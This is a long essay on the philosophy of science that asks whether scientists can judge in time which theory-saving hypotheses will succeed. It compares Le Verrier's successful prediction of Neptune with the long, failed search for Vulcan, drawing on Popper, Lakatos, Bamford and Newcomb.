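# Whether scientists can tell fruitful from degenerating rescues of a theory while they are happening

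## What a rescue of a theory is, and what it means to judge one in time

When an observation contradicts a scientific theory, scientists often keep the theory and change one of the other assumptions they used to derive the prediction. Such a change is called a rescue. Philosophers of science have argued for most of a century about when rescues are good practice. Some have led directly to discoveries while others have taken up decades of work and led nowhere, and it is not obvious that anyone could have told them apart at the time.

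The two usual examples both come from the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier. In 1846 he explained the irregular motion of Uranus by an unseen planet farther out, and observers in Berlin found Neptune close to where he had put it. In 1859 he explained a discrepancy in the motion of Mercury by unseen matter near the Sun. Astronomers spent decades looking for that body, which they called Vulcan, but it does not exist.

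### Duhem's problem

Newton's laws alone don't predict what we will see in the night sky. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains that a prediction also needs assumptions about the positions, masses and velocities of the heavenly bodies, including the Earth. Philosophers use the term "auxiliary hypotheses" for assumptions like these, which a prediction needs in addition to the theory being tested. An anomaly is an observation that conflicts with what the theory and its auxiliary hypotheses together predict.

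Write T for the theory, A₁ to Aₙ for the auxiliaries and O for the predicted observation. The argument then runs:

1. If T and A₁, A₂, … Aₙ are all true, then O.
2. Not O.
3. So at least one of T, A₁, A₂, … Aₙ is false.

For Uranus, T is Newton's laws of motion and gravitation. A₁ might be that there are seven planets, with Uranus the outermost, A₂ that gravity is the only force that noticeably affects a planet's motion, A₃ that the masses in the tables are right, and A₄ that the telescopes are reliable. These five statements can be true or false in 32 combinations. The failed prediction excludes only the combination in which all five are true. Newton's theory is true in 15 of the remaining 31.

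These counts are not probabilities. Astronomers in the 1840s had far more reason to trust Newton than to trust that their list of planets was complete, but that judgement came from evidence, not logic. A failed prediction shows that at least one assumption in the set is false, but not which one. Philosophers call this limit on testing Duhem's problem, after the French physicist Pierre Duhem, who discussed it in a 1906 book. In the notation of *Adhocness and Content-Increase* (Worrall 2003), a rescue is a move from T&A to T&A′, where A′ replaces some auxiliary assumption and the theory T stays the same. For Uranus, Le Verrier's A′ assumed eight planets.

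The auxiliaries also include theories about the instruments. In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968), the philosopher Imre Lakatos imagined that a radio observatory's positions for the satellites of a distant star contradicted the best theory of gravity. Physicists could conclude that the theory of gravity is wrong, but they could equally reject the theory of radio optics they used to turn signals into positions.

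His real example begins in 1815, when the English chemist William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. The Belgian chemist Jean Stas later measured chlorine at 35.5 and judged the idea baseless. Prout's defenders blamed impure samples and spent decades purifying them. The faulty assumption, which hardly anybody had thought to state, was that chemical methods can separate any two different pure elements. Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy gave it up after 1910, when they recognised what chemists now call isotopes, and 35.5 could then be understood as the average weight of chlorine's isotopes. So scientists facing an anomaly may have to choose which assumption to blame before anyone has considered the faulty one.

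### Popper's demand for a separate test

If a rescue is always available, a determined supporter can keep any theory forever. This worried Karl Popper, the Austrian-born philosopher who made openness to refutation the mark of science. Popper's lecture *Science* (1957) traces the worry to Vienna in 1919, where he described a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler, who immediately explained it by feelings of inferiority without having seen the child. Popper could not think of any behaviour that such a theory would not fit. A man who drowns a child and a man who dies trying to save one would both count as confirmations. He made a similar complaint about Marxists, who in his view had begun with testable predictions and, when these failed, reinterpreted theory and evidence until the two agreed. He wrote that such a rescue is always possible, but that it destroys or at least lowers the theory's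 scientific status.

But Popper did not want to ban rescues. In his chapter *Falsifiability* (1959), from *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, he accepts a new auxiliary hypothesis only if it makes the whole system more testable, so that the system forbids more than it did before. The Neptune hypothesis meets this rule, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives it as Popper's own example of a legitimate rescue. The revised system yielded the right motion for Uranus and also implied the existence of a planet of roughly known mass and orbit, which astronomers could look for. The standard contrast is the epicycle in ancient astronomy, a small circle added to a planet's main orbit to account for its periodic backward motion. On the usual telling, which Worrall reports with some caution, the added circle reproduces the backward motion and implies nothing else that anyone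 could check.

"Independently testable" has two senses here. Worrall means independent of the phenomena that had already tested the old system, as seeing Neptune is independent of measuring Uranus again. Mayer (2012), writing about the same case, means independent of the theory in danger. A telescope pointed at the right patch of sky can show whether a planet is there, whether or not Newton's laws hold. Neptune's existence was independently testable in both senses, which helps explain why philosophers find it a convenient example.

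The rule applies regardless of the motive for a rescue. The philosophers Colin Howson and Peter Urbach objected to critics of ad hoc hypotheses that the Neptune hypothesis was itself ad hoc, because astronomers proposed it only to save Newton's theory, yet it succeeded. (Definitions of "ad hoc" vary, but they share the idea that the rescue removes the anomaly and has no other support.) *Howson and Urbach vs Popper* (2018), a post on the blog Conjectures and Refutations, replies that Popper never condemned a hypothesis for its origin. The text of the rule supports this reply.

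A harder objection concerns what "more testable" means. It can't mean that the new system has all the consequences of the old one and some extra, because the two systems contradict each other. T&A entails that there are seven planets and T&A′ that there are eight. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum raised this objection in 1976 against several of Popper's definitions, and Worrall concedes that those definitions cannot be saved but keeps the intuition behind them. One can still ask, more loosely, whether the rescue gives people something new to look for besides the anomaly that prompted it. That is probably enough for most of the cases that philosophers discuss.

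### Lakatos's research programmes

Popper's rule applies to one change at a time. Lakatos, his colleague at the London School of Economics, proposed instead to appraise the long series of theories that such changes produce, which he called a research programme. The theories in a programme share a hard core, the central claims that supporters decide not to give up. They differ in their auxiliary hypotheses, which form a "protective belt" around the core. For Newtonians, the core was the laws of motion and gravitation. A programme also includes hints about what to change next. For example, when a planet strays from its predicted path, a Newtonian looks for another body pulling on it.

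Lakatos then defined two sorts of progress. A programme makes theoretical progress when each new version makes a novel prediction, meaning one that its predecessor did not make. It makes empirical progress when observation confirms some of these predictions. A programme that does both is progressive. It is degenerating if its changes yield no novel predictions, or only ones that fail. In the 1968 paper, Lakatos required a programme to make novel predictions consistently but to have them confirmed only "intermittently", and he acknowledged that this leaves room for a good deal of stubbornness.

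An imaginary case in the paper shows both sorts of progress. A planet strays from its predicted path, and a Newtonian proposes that a small unseen planet is responsible. Telescopes find nothing, so he proposes that a cloud of cosmic dust hides it, and sends a satellite to look for the cloud. The satellite finds no cloud, and he blames the theory behind its instruments. Each revision adds a prediction, so the programme makes theoretical progress throughout. Lakatos lets the last revision succeed and calls the whole sequence an outstanding success. But just before that revision succeeds, nothing in the story distinguishes a Newtonian about to make a discovery from one whose revisions will never succeed.

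The word "novel" also needs defining. Lakatos first meant a fact that was not already known. Under that definition, Einstein's general theory of relativity gets no credit for explaining the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, because astronomers had known about it for decades. Lakatos's colleague Elie Zahar found this absurd and proposed that a known fact can also count as novel if the programme's hard core was not built to explain it. Lakatos accepted the amendment. Under it, Mercury's orbit counts, because Einstein was working on other problems. The amendment is sensible, but it makes a verdict of "progressive" depend partly on what a theorist was trying to do.

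### Four questions about one rescue

People who call a rescue good or bad can mean several things by it:

1. Is the rescue true?
2. Can anyone test it independently?
3. Has the research programme been progressive so far?
4. Is it reasonable to go on working on it?

Whether a rescue is true usually can't be known until later. In 1859 there either was or was not a planet inside Mercury's orbit, but at the time anyone could judge only how probable it was. Popper kept the question of truth separate from his own problem of distinguishing science from pseudo-science, and he allowed that a pseudo-science may be right by accident. The link between progress and truth is also weaker than it looks. Lakatos told Popper that he needed a further principle, that theories which pass severe tests are more likely to be near the truth, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that Lakatos needed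 such a principle just as much.

In principle, people can judge whether a rescue is testable when it is proposed, since that depends on what the hypothesis implies and what instruments exist. But they sometimes get it wrong, as Popper did in the passage that lays down his rule. His example of a bad rescue was the contraction hypothesis of George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz, according to which moving bodies shrink slightly along their direction of motion. It explained why Albert Michelson and Edward Morley had failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. Popper wrote that the hypothesis had no falsifiable consequences. Grünbaum pointed out in 1959 that it did, and Popper added a footnote admitting the mistake, though he still thought the hypothesis less testable than special relativity.

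A test can also exist in principle long before anyone can carry it out. If the Earth goes round the Sun, the nearer stars should appear to shift against the farther ones over a year. After Copernicus published his theory in 1543, astronomers saw no shift. His followers could answer that the stars were too far away for it to show. They were right, but astronomers had no instrument that could confirm it until 1838.

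Anyone can consult the programme's record at any date, because it is a matter of history. But it is a record of the whole programme, not of the particular rescue. By 1859 the Newtonian programme had perhaps the best record in science, with Neptune as its latest triumph, yet the planet proposed near the Sun to rescue it did not exist. The record can also change. Lakatos insisted that degenerating programmes sometimes recover, so a verdict on the record applies only to the time when it is made.

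Scientists must decide whether to keep working on a theory before they know what they will find. The decision depends on how much effort the search takes, how valuable a discovery would be and what else they could be doing. If a search takes one unit of effort and a discovery would be worth fifty, a 5 per cent chance of success is worth 2.5 units, so the search is worthwhile even though the hypothesis is very probably false. By-products count as well. Lakatos thought the effort to purify the elements would have been worthwhile even if Prout's idea had been baseless. But he declined to turn his appraisals into advice. He held that scientists may stay with a degenerating programme as long as they admit how badly it is doing, and his friend Paul Feyerabend thought this concession was fatal to his position.

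The failure to find Vulcan refuted astronomers who said in 1860 that the planet existed, but not those who said only that it was worth looking for.

### What counts as judging in time

A judgement counts here as made in time only if it rests on evidence and alternatives available when it was made. Nobody in 1860 could have preferred general relativity to Vulcan, because general relativity did not exist, so Le Verrier can't be criticised for failing to. Likewise, nobody gets credit for a reason that became a good one only because of later events.

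A careful estimate can meet the standard for judging in time and still turn out wrong, and a guess can be right by luck, without any ability to tell good rescues from bad ones. If nine rescues in ten fail, a critic who condemns all of them will be right nine times in ten but will miss every successful rescue, such as Neptune. The relevant skill is giving better marks, at the time, to the rescues that go on to succeed.

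Several kinds of evidence bear on whether scientists can judge a rescue in time. Papers and letters from before an outcome are the most direct, because they show which rivals scientists took seriously, and a long run of them can show when a case began to weaken. But they come from a small number of episodes, most of them famous, usually because of how they ended. Philosophical argument can show that a proposed rule gives the wrong verdict, or gives none until late, but not how often working scientists judge well without a rule. Probability models start with a person's confidence in the theory and in each auxiliary assumption before the failure, and compute how much each should fall afterwards, so their results are only as good as the starting numbers.

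The requirement about alternatives is the hardest to check, since no one can list the theories that nobody has thought of. Past science gives some idea of how often such a theory later won. Experiments on hindsight bias, the tendency to find an outcome more foreseeable once one knows it, suggest how far to discount confident retellings of old cases, such as that of Neptune. Philosophers' verdicts on research programmes still under way are useful because they were published before the results came in. Scientists' recorded forecasts are useful for the same reason, although forecasting one experiment is not the same as judging a rescue. The revisions that people are now making to arguments about the risks of artificial intelligence still have no known outcome. Anyone judging them today can ask whether they are testable, what their record is and whether the work is worth continuing, but can give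 only a probability that they are true.

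## Neptune and Vulcan when each was proposed

Le Verrier proposed unseen bodies to explain anomalies in the orbits of both Uranus and Mercury. Almost everyone who recounts the two cases knows how they ended, and at least one participant made his own role look better once he knew. What astronomers wrote before Neptune was found in September 1846 and, for Mercury, before the end of 1860 is better evidence.

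### Uranus falls behind its tables

William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, but several earlier astronomers had recorded it as a star, and their records were valuable because they covered much more of its orbit. When Alexis Bouvard published tables of its motion in 1821, he couldn't find an orbit that fitted both the old records and the new observations, so he discarded the old records. Bamford (1989), in *Popper, Refutation and 'Avoidance' of Refutation*, points out that this was implausible because it meant four astronomers had each made uncharacteristic errors whenever they observed Uranus.

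The tables soon failed anyway. By 1832 Uranus was half an arcminute behind its predicted place (an arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree), and by 1844 it was two arcminutes behind. Two arcminutes is only a fifteenth of the Moon's apparent width, but astronomers expected to predict planets' positions to within a few arcseconds, or sixtieths of an arcminute.

*The contrivance of Neptune* (Krajnović, 2016) lists several explanations for Uranus's unexpected motion: a comet that had struck it around the time of its discovery, a fluid that slowed it down, a massive moon, an unseen planet, and a failure of Newton's law far from the Sun. By 1846 the first three faced serious objections. A single collision would have left Uranus on one ellipse before the impact and another after it, but Le Verrier showed that no ellipse fitted even the observations made since its discovery in 1781. A fluid thick enough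 to slow Uranus should have had visible effects elsewhere in the solar system, and someone would probably have seen a moon that heavy.

The remaining explanations were an unknown planet and a flaw in the law of gravity. The German astronomer Friedrich Bessel suggested an outer planet in private letters in the early 1820s. He also wondered whether gravity might depend on what bodies are made of, but he found no sign of this when he swung pendulums of different materials. George Airy, who became Astronomer Royal in 1835, was harder to persuade. *Selected Excerpts of Correspondence, Concerning the Discovery of Neptune*, an online collection from the history of astronomy journal DIO, includes his 1834 reply to Thomas Hussey, a clergyman who had suggested an outer body. Airy answered that nobody could locate such a planet until observers had followed Uranus through several revolutions. Uranus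 takes 84 years to orbit the Sun, so this would have required centuries of data.

In November 1845 Airy asked John Couch Adams, a young Cambridge mathematician, whether his proposed planet also explained the errors in Uranus's distance from the Sun. MacTutor's *Mathematical discovery of planets* describes the question as an attempt to distinguish a new planet from a failure of the inverse-square law. Adams did not reply. Airy put the same question to Le Verrier in June 1846, saying that he expected the answer to be no, and Le Verrier's immediate reply impressed him so much that he began to press for a search. Airy's question was a good way to judge a rescue while it was happening, because it tested a second consequence of the hypothesis.

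Few astronomers preferred to change the law of gravitation. Bamford finds that by the late 1830s most who expressed a view publicly favoured an outer planet. Adams wrote after Neptune's discovery that the law was too firmly established to give up until everything else had failed. But *John Couch Adams' account of the discovery of Neptune* also quotes a note from July 1841, when he was still a student, in which he planned to find out whether an undiscovered planet was responsible for Uranus's irregular motion.

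Airy's recollections are less reliable. On 9 July 1846 he wrote to James Challis, the director of the Cambridge Observatory, that there was "a possible shadow of reason" for suspecting a planet. DIO's *The Retrospective Construction of History* shows that when Airy quoted this letter in November, after the discovery, he left out the words "a possible shadow of". He also claimed to have told a meeting in June that a discovery was extremely probable, but the minutes do not record this. However, four days after the July letter, he told Challis that the search mattered more than any current work that could wait, so he may have thought it worthwhile even though he doubted there was a planet.

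### How Le Verrier and Adams inferred a position

Astronomers knew how to calculate the effect of a known planet on another. Le Verrier and Adams had to work backwards, from the effect to the planet. The abstract of Adams's 1846 paper sets out his method, which went roughly like this:

1. Subtract the pulls of Jupiter and Saturn from the observed motion of Uranus. This left errors as large as 93 arcseconds in 1712 and 67 in 1840.
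2. Assume a distance for the new planet. Adams took twice the distance of Uranus, following Bode's law, a numerical pattern in the spacing of the planets with no physical theory behind it.
3. Write the error at each date as a formula containing the new planet's mass, its position and the shape of its orbit. The formula also needs small corrections to the orbit of Uranus, since Bouvard had fitted that orbit without the planet.
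4. Set each formula equal to the observed error, which gives more equations than unknowns, and find the values that make the squares of the remaining errors add up to as little as possible.

Adams's *An Explanation of the observed Irregularities in the Motion of Uranus* reports that his hypothetical planet accounted well for Uranus's motion from the 1780s to 1840, leaving no error larger than 2.4 arcseconds. After 1840 the errors grew, reaching about 12 arcseconds in 1845, and he reduced the planet's assumed distance from the Sun by about a thirtieth to bring them down.

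Le Verrier worked independently and published as he went. On 1 June 1846 he put the planet at a longitude of about 325 degrees (its direction from the Sun, measured around the plane of the Earth's orbit) and thought he might be off by 10 degrees. On 31 August he gave a mass and a full orbit, and said a good telescope should show the planet as a small disc instead of a point.

Few astronomers hurried to look for the planet. Johann Encke, who ran the Berlin Observatory, had a low opinion of the theory. Challis began a search at the end of July and recorded the planet without recognising it. On 23 September a letter from Le Verrier reached Encke's assistant, Johann Galle, who searched that night with a student, Heinrich d'Arrest. They looked for a disc and couldn't find one. D'Arrest then suggested checking the stars against a new chart, and soon after midnight they found a star that was not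 on the chart. By the next night it had moved. Its longitude was 326°57′, and Le Verrier's prediction for that date works out at 325°58′.

### The right direction and the wrong orbit

Neptune did not follow the orbit that either man had predicted. Le Verrier had put its average distance from the Sun at about 36 times the Earth's, and Adams at about 37 times, but the real figure is only 30. Both had also made the planet much too heavy and its orbit markedly elongated, when the real orbit is almost a circle. Physics Today's *The curious aftermath of Neptune's discovery* recounts the part played by the Harvard mathematician Benjamin Peirce, who in 1847 called the discovery a happy accident. Le Verrier had calculated that the planet's average distance must be between roughly 35 and 38 times the Earth's, and Neptune lay outside those limits, so Peirce thought Galle had found a different planet.

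Peirce was right about the orbit, but the predicted position was not just luck. Uranus overtook Neptune in about 1821. Until then Neptune was ahead and pulled Uranus forward, and afterwards it was behind and pulled Uranus back. The date of the switch shows fairly directly where the unseen planet was then, whatever its exact distance. The philosopher George Smith, in *Closing the Loop*, explains the success mainly by this timing, since the observations happened to cover the years before and after Uranus passed Neptune. The mistakes in the predicted orbits also partly cancelled out. A heavier planet farther away exerts a similar pull to a lighter one closer in, and Le Verrier's elongated orbit brought his planet in to about 33 astronomical units in the years when the pull mattered most.

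An error of one degree was still smaller than anyone could reasonably have expected. On 2 September 1846 Adams told Airy that a shorter distance, of about 34 astronomical units, would probably fit the observations even better and would put the planet near longitude 315 degrees. This change brought his distance closer to the true value but moved his predicted position several degrees further from the planet. In June Le Verrier had estimated an error of 10 degrees, which seems about right for the method. Even that accuracy was an achievement, because a random guess would land within 10 degrees of the planet only one time in eighteen.

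### Bamford's argument about unexplored space

Bamford thinks Le Verrier and Adams had no need to defend Newton's law, although philosophers often describe them as defending it against an apparent refutation. Given Duhem's problem, the failed prediction counted against the law only if astronomers had good reason to believe the auxiliary hypotheses. The crucial hypothesis was that Jupiter and Saturn were the only planets with a noticeable effect on Uranus. Nobody had tested it, and astronomers assumed it because they had to assume something before they could calculate an orbit.

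Most of Bamford's case is an argument that astronomers were unlikely to have already noticed another large planet, if one existed. Uranus is just visible to the naked eye, yet astronomers had used telescopes for more than a century and a half before anyone recognised it as a planet. Neptune is about six times dimmer. Roughly 4,850 stars are brighter than the sixth magnitude, about the brightness of Uranus, but 41,000 are brighter than the eighth, about that of Neptune. Most observers who measured star positions used fixed instruments at low magnification, so they could not have noticed a planet's disc or its slow motion. The French astronomer Joseph Lalande recorded Neptune on two nights in May 1795, but when the positions didn't agree, he put this down to his own error.

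Other astronomers had searched for new members of the solar system and found five small asteroids between 1801 and 1845. But they expected more asteroids outside the narrow band of sky in which the large planets move, so they mostly searched there. They also lacked good charts of faint stars. The Berlin Academy had begun a suitable set in the 1820s, but it was incomplete and would cover less than half of the band even when finished.

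I think astronomers who posited a planet beyond Uranus were giving up an assumption with almost no evidence, that Uranus was the outermost planet, to keep Newton's well-supported law of gravitation. This doesn't show that the new planet was probable, since a lack of evidence against a planet isn't evidence for one. The case for it rested on the failure of the other explanations and on how well a single planet fitted more than a century of errors in Uranus's predicted positions.

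The verdict also depended on timing. If Uranus had been half a revolution behind its actual position when Herschel found it, it would have stayed far from Neptune until the 1870s, and the errors in its tables would probably have appeared decades later. By 1875 astronomers had found more than 150 asteroids, most of them much fainter than Neptune. A missing planet would then have been harder to believe in, so the same errors would have counted more heavily against Newton's law.

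### Mercury in 1859

On 12 September 1859 Le Verrier reported to the Academy of Sciences in Paris on the motion of Mercury. Mercury's perihelion, the point in its orbit closest to the Sun, moves slowly round the Sun. Le Verrier calculated that the pulls of the known planets should move it by about 527 arcseconds per century, but the observed motion was about 38 arcseconds greater. The discrepancy was tiny but hard to dismiss, because his best data were timings of Mercury's transits across the face of the Sun, which go back to 1697 and fix the planet's position very precisely. Later astronomers raised the discrepancy to 43 arcseconds.

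Le Verrier first considered whether a known planet could explain the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. Venus accounts for more than half of the predicted motion of Mercury's perihelion, so making Venus at least a tenth heavier would close the gap. But Venus also slowly changes the tilt of the Earth's axis to its orbit, and a heavier Venus would have spoiled the agreement between theory and observation there. Le Verrier therefore kept the accepted mass of Venus, an auxiliary hypothesis that had independent support.

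Next he tried an unseen planet inside Mercury's orbit. He could not work out where it was from the 38 arcseconds. For Uranus he had a long series of errors that grew, shrank and changed direction, but for Mercury he had only one steady drift, which many combinations of mass and distance could produce. A planet at a little under half of Mercury's distance from the Sun would need about Mercury's mass, and one closer in would need more.

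Le Verrier recognised that a planet that size should be bright enough to see during a total eclipse, when the Moon blocks the Sun's glare, and should sometimes cross the face of the Sun. Nobody had reliably reported either, so he leaned towards a ring of small bodies, which MacTutor's *12th September* describes as a second asteroid belt, and asked observers to watch for the larger ones crossing the Sun.

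### Lescarbault's spot

A country doctor named Edmond Lescarbault then wrote that on 26 March 1859, from his home-made observatory at Orgères, he had watched a small round black spot cross part of the Sun. Le Verrier visited and questioned him, and came away convinced. The Spectator's *The "New Planet" and Its Discoverers*, published on 14 January 1860, describes the doctor's equipment, which included a pendulum made from an ivory ball and string. He did his sums in charcoal on a board because he lacked paper. The article gave the planet an orbital period of 19 days and 17 hours, an orbit tilted by 12 degrees and a diameter of 310 leagues, or nearly 1,000 miles.

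The magazine treated the planet as an established addition to science and Lescarbault's sighting as the completion of Le Verrier's work, but it also reported that people in Paris and London had raised doubts at once. Benjamin Scott, an official of the City of London, claimed to have seen a planet crossing the Sun in 1847. His planet was about four times as wide as Lescarbault's, so he concluded that there must be two.

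One of three things anyone could check about Lescarbault's planet in 1860 was its mass. Le Verrier estimated it at about a seventeenth of Mercury's, far too little to produce the 38-arcsecond anomaly. Even if Lescarbault had seen a real planet, it would not have explained the anomaly without many other bodies.

Vulcan should also have crossed the face of the Sun often, about three times every two years by a rough calculation from the published orbit. The German astronomer Heinrich Schwabe had been observing the Sun on most clear days since 1826, at first in the hope of finding such a planet, and had discovered the sunspot cycle instead. An observer looking once a day would miss most transits, since they would last a few hours at most, and could easily overlook so small a spot. But over three decades Schwabe might well have seen a few.

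The last question was whether anyone else had been watching the Sun. Clouds covered most of France that day, but Emmanuel Liais, a French astronomer who had worked under Le Verrier in Paris, was observing it from Brazil. In 1860 he published a flat denial, saying he had been looking at the same time with a more powerful telescope and had seen no planet. His report alone doesn't settle the matter, but he was a trained observer with the better instrument, and the only evidence against him was an amateur's record of one afternoon.

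### The two proposals compared

The table uses only evidence that astronomers had by September 1846 for Neptune and by the end of 1860 for Vulcan.

| | Planet beyond Uranus | Planet or ring inside Mercury's orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the assumption being replaced | Very little: no one had searched the region properly | Moderate against a large planet, from eclipses and observations of the Sun; weak against a ring of tiny bodies |
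| Independent testability | High: a telescope could find the planet, and it should also disturb Saturn | High for a planet, through transits and eclipses; low for a ring of bodies too small to see |
| Precision of the prediction | A longitude, a mass and the apparent size of the disc | A trade-off between mass and distance, with no position; Lescarbault's orbit rested on one sighting |
| Earlier observations against the body | None of any weight | No reliable sighting at eclipses or in transit; Liais's denial |
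| Track record of the method | Newton's law had survived earlier anomalies, but no one had found a planet this way | The same record, with Neptune added |

The last row favours Vulcan, since an astronomer judging by track record alone would have given it better odds than Neptune. In the 1740s the French mathematician Alexis Clairaut proposed changing Newton's law to account for the Moon's motion, but a fuller calculation showed that the law needed no change. In the 1780s Pierre-Simon Laplace explained a long-standing discrepancy in the motions of Jupiter and Saturn by their pulls on each other. These were good reasons to trust the law in 1846, but neither case involved an unseen body. By 1859 Le Verrier had found one himself. *A special centennial* (Sheehan and Misch, 2016) says that he applied to Mercury the assumption that had succeeded with Neptune.

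The other rows mostly favour Neptune, and astronomers could have seen this by 1860. The difference in precision matters because Galle could use a longitude to point his telescope, but nobody could work out when or where to look from the 38 arcseconds. The first and fourth rows matter more, because they show that Bamford's argument gives a different answer for Mercury. People had already been looking near the Sun, so proposing a large planet there was not a guess about unexplored space. Le Verrier had accepted this in 1859, months before Liais published anything.

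Those differences justified giving a single planet inside Mercury's orbit clearly worse odds than the planet beyond Uranus had deserved, but they didn't justify much confidence that the whole approach would fail. The ring was still consistent with the earlier observations because its members were too small to see, though this also made it harder to test. The differences also gave no one a reason to drop Newton's law, which had just passed its most famous test and had no rival that explained Mercury's orbit. Looking for Vulcan took little extra effort, since astronomers already watched the Sun and travelled to eclipses.

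## How the case for Vulcan weakened between 1860 and 1915

Observers announced a dozen or more discoveries of Vulcan in the two decades after 1860, none of which anyone replicated, according to *The Lessons of a Ghost Planet* (Nautilus, 2016) by the science writer Thomas Levenson. Small round sunspots are common, so astronomers should have expected such reports whether or not the planet existed. Better evidence would have been an orbit accurate enough to predict the next transit, or two independent observers seeing the same object in the same place.

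### A missing transit and a disputed eclipse

In 1876 someone reported a round spot on the Sun, which photographs later showed to be an ordinary sunspot. The report prompted Le Verrier to try to work out Vulcan's orbit from old records. He picked out a handful of sightings that might belong to one body and fitted an orbit of about 33 days to them. The new orbit made a transit possible on 22 March 1877, but astronomers who watched the Sun that day saw no transit. Le Verrier died six months later, still convinced that Vulcan existed.

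The failure was strong evidence against that orbit but only weak evidence against the planet. Le Verrier had not promised a transit, because a planet on a tilted orbit usually passes above or below the Sun as seen from Earth. Some of the sightings he used were also probably sunspots. The change of period was more worrying. Lescarbault's planet had taken less than 20 days to orbit the Sun, so after 17 years nobody knew Vulcan's period even roughly.

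On 29 July 1878 a total eclipse crossed the western United States. James Craig Watson, the director of the observatory at Michigan and a successful asteroid hunter, saw what he called "a ruddy star" close to the Sun, at about magnitude 4½, visible to the naked eye on a dark night. Lewis Swift, who had discovered several comets, also reported unknown objects from a site near Denver. For a few weeks their reports seemed to confirm each other, but Swift's corrected positions did not match Watson's.

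Christian Peters, a rival asteroid hunter, argued that Watson's objects were two known stars in the constellation Cancer. Watson had recorded where his telescope was pointing by making pencil marks on cardboard circles, and Peters argued that the likely error in the marks was large enough for Watson to have mistaken the stars for planets. Peters disliked Watson and had never believed in Vulcan, but anyone could check his argument about the size of the error.

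Even if Watson did see a planet, it could not have explained Mercury's orbit. Le Verrier needed a body of roughly Mercury's mass, and Mercury would have looked far brighter than magnitude 4½ in that position. A rough calculation from Mercury's size and brightness puts the mass of Watson's planet at less than a thousandth of what was required. His report also suggests that observers could see faint objects during an eclipse, so they should easily have noticed a planet heavy enough to explain the orbit. After 1878 a careful astronomer should have given up on a single large planet.

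### A better measurement of the anomaly

The evidence for the anomaly itself grew stronger. In 1882 Simon Newcomb, who ran the office that prepared the American astronomical tables, added six more transits of Mercury to Le Verrier's data and raised the unexplained motion from 38 to 43 arcseconds per century. If Le Verrier had made a mistake, better data would probably have shrunk the discrepancy.

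In 1894 Asaph Hall wrote in *A Suggestion in the Theory of Mercury* that he could not doubt the result but would like to see it confirmed by ordinary observations of the planet's position, since both men had relied on transits. Newcomb was already doing something close to this. *The Elements of the Four Inner Planets and the Fundamental Constants*, which he published in 1895, combined the transits with about 62,000 observations of the Sun, Mercury, Venus and Mars from thirteen observatories. He found that Mercury's perihelion moves by 575.1 arcseconds per century, of which the pulls of the known planets account for 531.7.

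He also found three smaller discrepancies. The orbits of Venus and Mars were each shifting slightly more than predicted, and the shape of Mercury's orbit was changing at a slightly different rate than predicted. Smith reports that the discrepancy for Venus, which was three times its probable error, disappeared when an astronomer recalculated the planet's motion in the 1950s. Newcomb's figure for Mars was also much too large. Astronomers in 1895 therefore had one real anomaly and several doubtful ones, and an explanation that accounted for all of them would have been partly fitted to errors.

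### Rings of small bodies and a flattened Sun

The ring of small bodies that Le Verrier had preferred in 1859 was harder to test by telescope than a single planet, but its gravity would still affect the planets' orbits. A ring tilted relative to a planet's orbit slowly turns the plane of that orbit. A ring in the plane of Mercury's orbit would not turn that plane, but it would disturb the orbit of Venus. Hall mentioned this kind of objection in 1894, and Smith says Newcomb rejected many proposed explanations because they conflicted with the orbits of the other inner planets.

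Photographs then limited how large the bodies could be. Astronomers from the Lick Observatory in California photographed the sky around the Sun at the eclipses of 1901, 1905 and 1908. By 1908 they could record stars down to about the eighth magnitude, and they found no unknown body. An object near the Sun that was just too faint to photograph would be about 30 miles across. Mercury is about a hundred times wider, so it would take about a million such objects to match its mass. William Campbell and Charles Perrine, who led the work, considered the search for a planet finished.

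A flattened Sun was a more testable idea. If the Sun bulges at its equator, the extra matter slightly changes its pull at close range, which moves Mercury's perihelion forward. To produce 43 arcseconds, the Sun's equatorial diameter would have to exceed its polar diameter by about one arcsecond. Astronomers measured the Sun with heliometers and ruled out a bulge of that size. This rescue failed quickly because it made a definite prediction that astronomers could already test.

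### Hall's change to the law of gravity

Hall's own suggestion was to alter Newton's law. He wrote that "at present, no explanation of this motion remains", and asked how far the force would have to depart from an exact inverse square. In 1873 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand had derived the formula he needed. Suppose gravity weakens with distance to the power 2 + δ instead of 2. A planet on a nearly circular orbit then moves through an angle of 180°/√(1 − δ) between its closest and farthest points from the Sun. If δ is zero, the angle is exactly 180° and the perihelion stays where it is. If δ is very small, the perihelion moves forward by about 180° × δ on each orbit, which is 648,000 × δ arcseconds. Mercury makes about 415 orbits in a century, so

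δ = 43 / (415 × 648,000) ≈ 0.00000016.

Hall chose the exponent 2.00000016 to fit Mercury, so the fit to Mercury was no evidence for it. But once he had fixed it, the law also made predictions for every other orbit. It added about 17 arcseconds per century to the motion of Venus's perihelion, 10 to the Earth's and 5½ to that of Mars. All three figures agreed with Newcomb's measurements within their uncertainties.

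Hall had named the Moon's orbit as another likely place to find a departure from Newton's law. The Moon makes about 1,337 orbits in a century, so his exponent should shift the point where it comes closest to the Earth by an extra 139 arcseconds per century. In 1894 the existing calculations of the Moon's motion were not accurate enough to test this. The mathematician Ernest Brown was working on a better theory of the Moon's motion, and by 1903 he could say that the exponent differed from 2 by no more than 0.00000004, a quarter of the difference Hall required.

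Hall's law was probably the easiest to test of all the replacements for Vulcan, and it was not a desperate move. It replaced Newton's law rather than an auxiliary hypothesis, so it was not an attempt to rescue it. The test took nine years because it depended on a long calculation.

### Newcomb's assessment in 1895

In a chapter on the possible explanations, Newcomb considered a flattened Sun, a ring inside Mercury's orbit, a cloud of diffuse matter, a ring of planets between Mercury and Venus, and a change in the law of gravity. None of the chapter's headings mentions a lone planet inside Mercury's orbit.

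Newcomb concluded that the ring outside Mercury's orbit was the only one of these hypotheses that fit the observations, but called it "too improbable to be accepted". Such a ring would lie where astronomers regularly observed Mercury, and nobody had seen any part of it. He was right to give this more weight than the fit, because many of the discrepancies he was trying to explain turned out to be wrong.

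Newcomb still had to publish tables that predicted where the planets would be, so he adopted Hall's correction and applied it to all four inner planets. Smith thinks he believed at the time that the correction might have a physical basis, but the tables needed a correction whether or not he believed in it.

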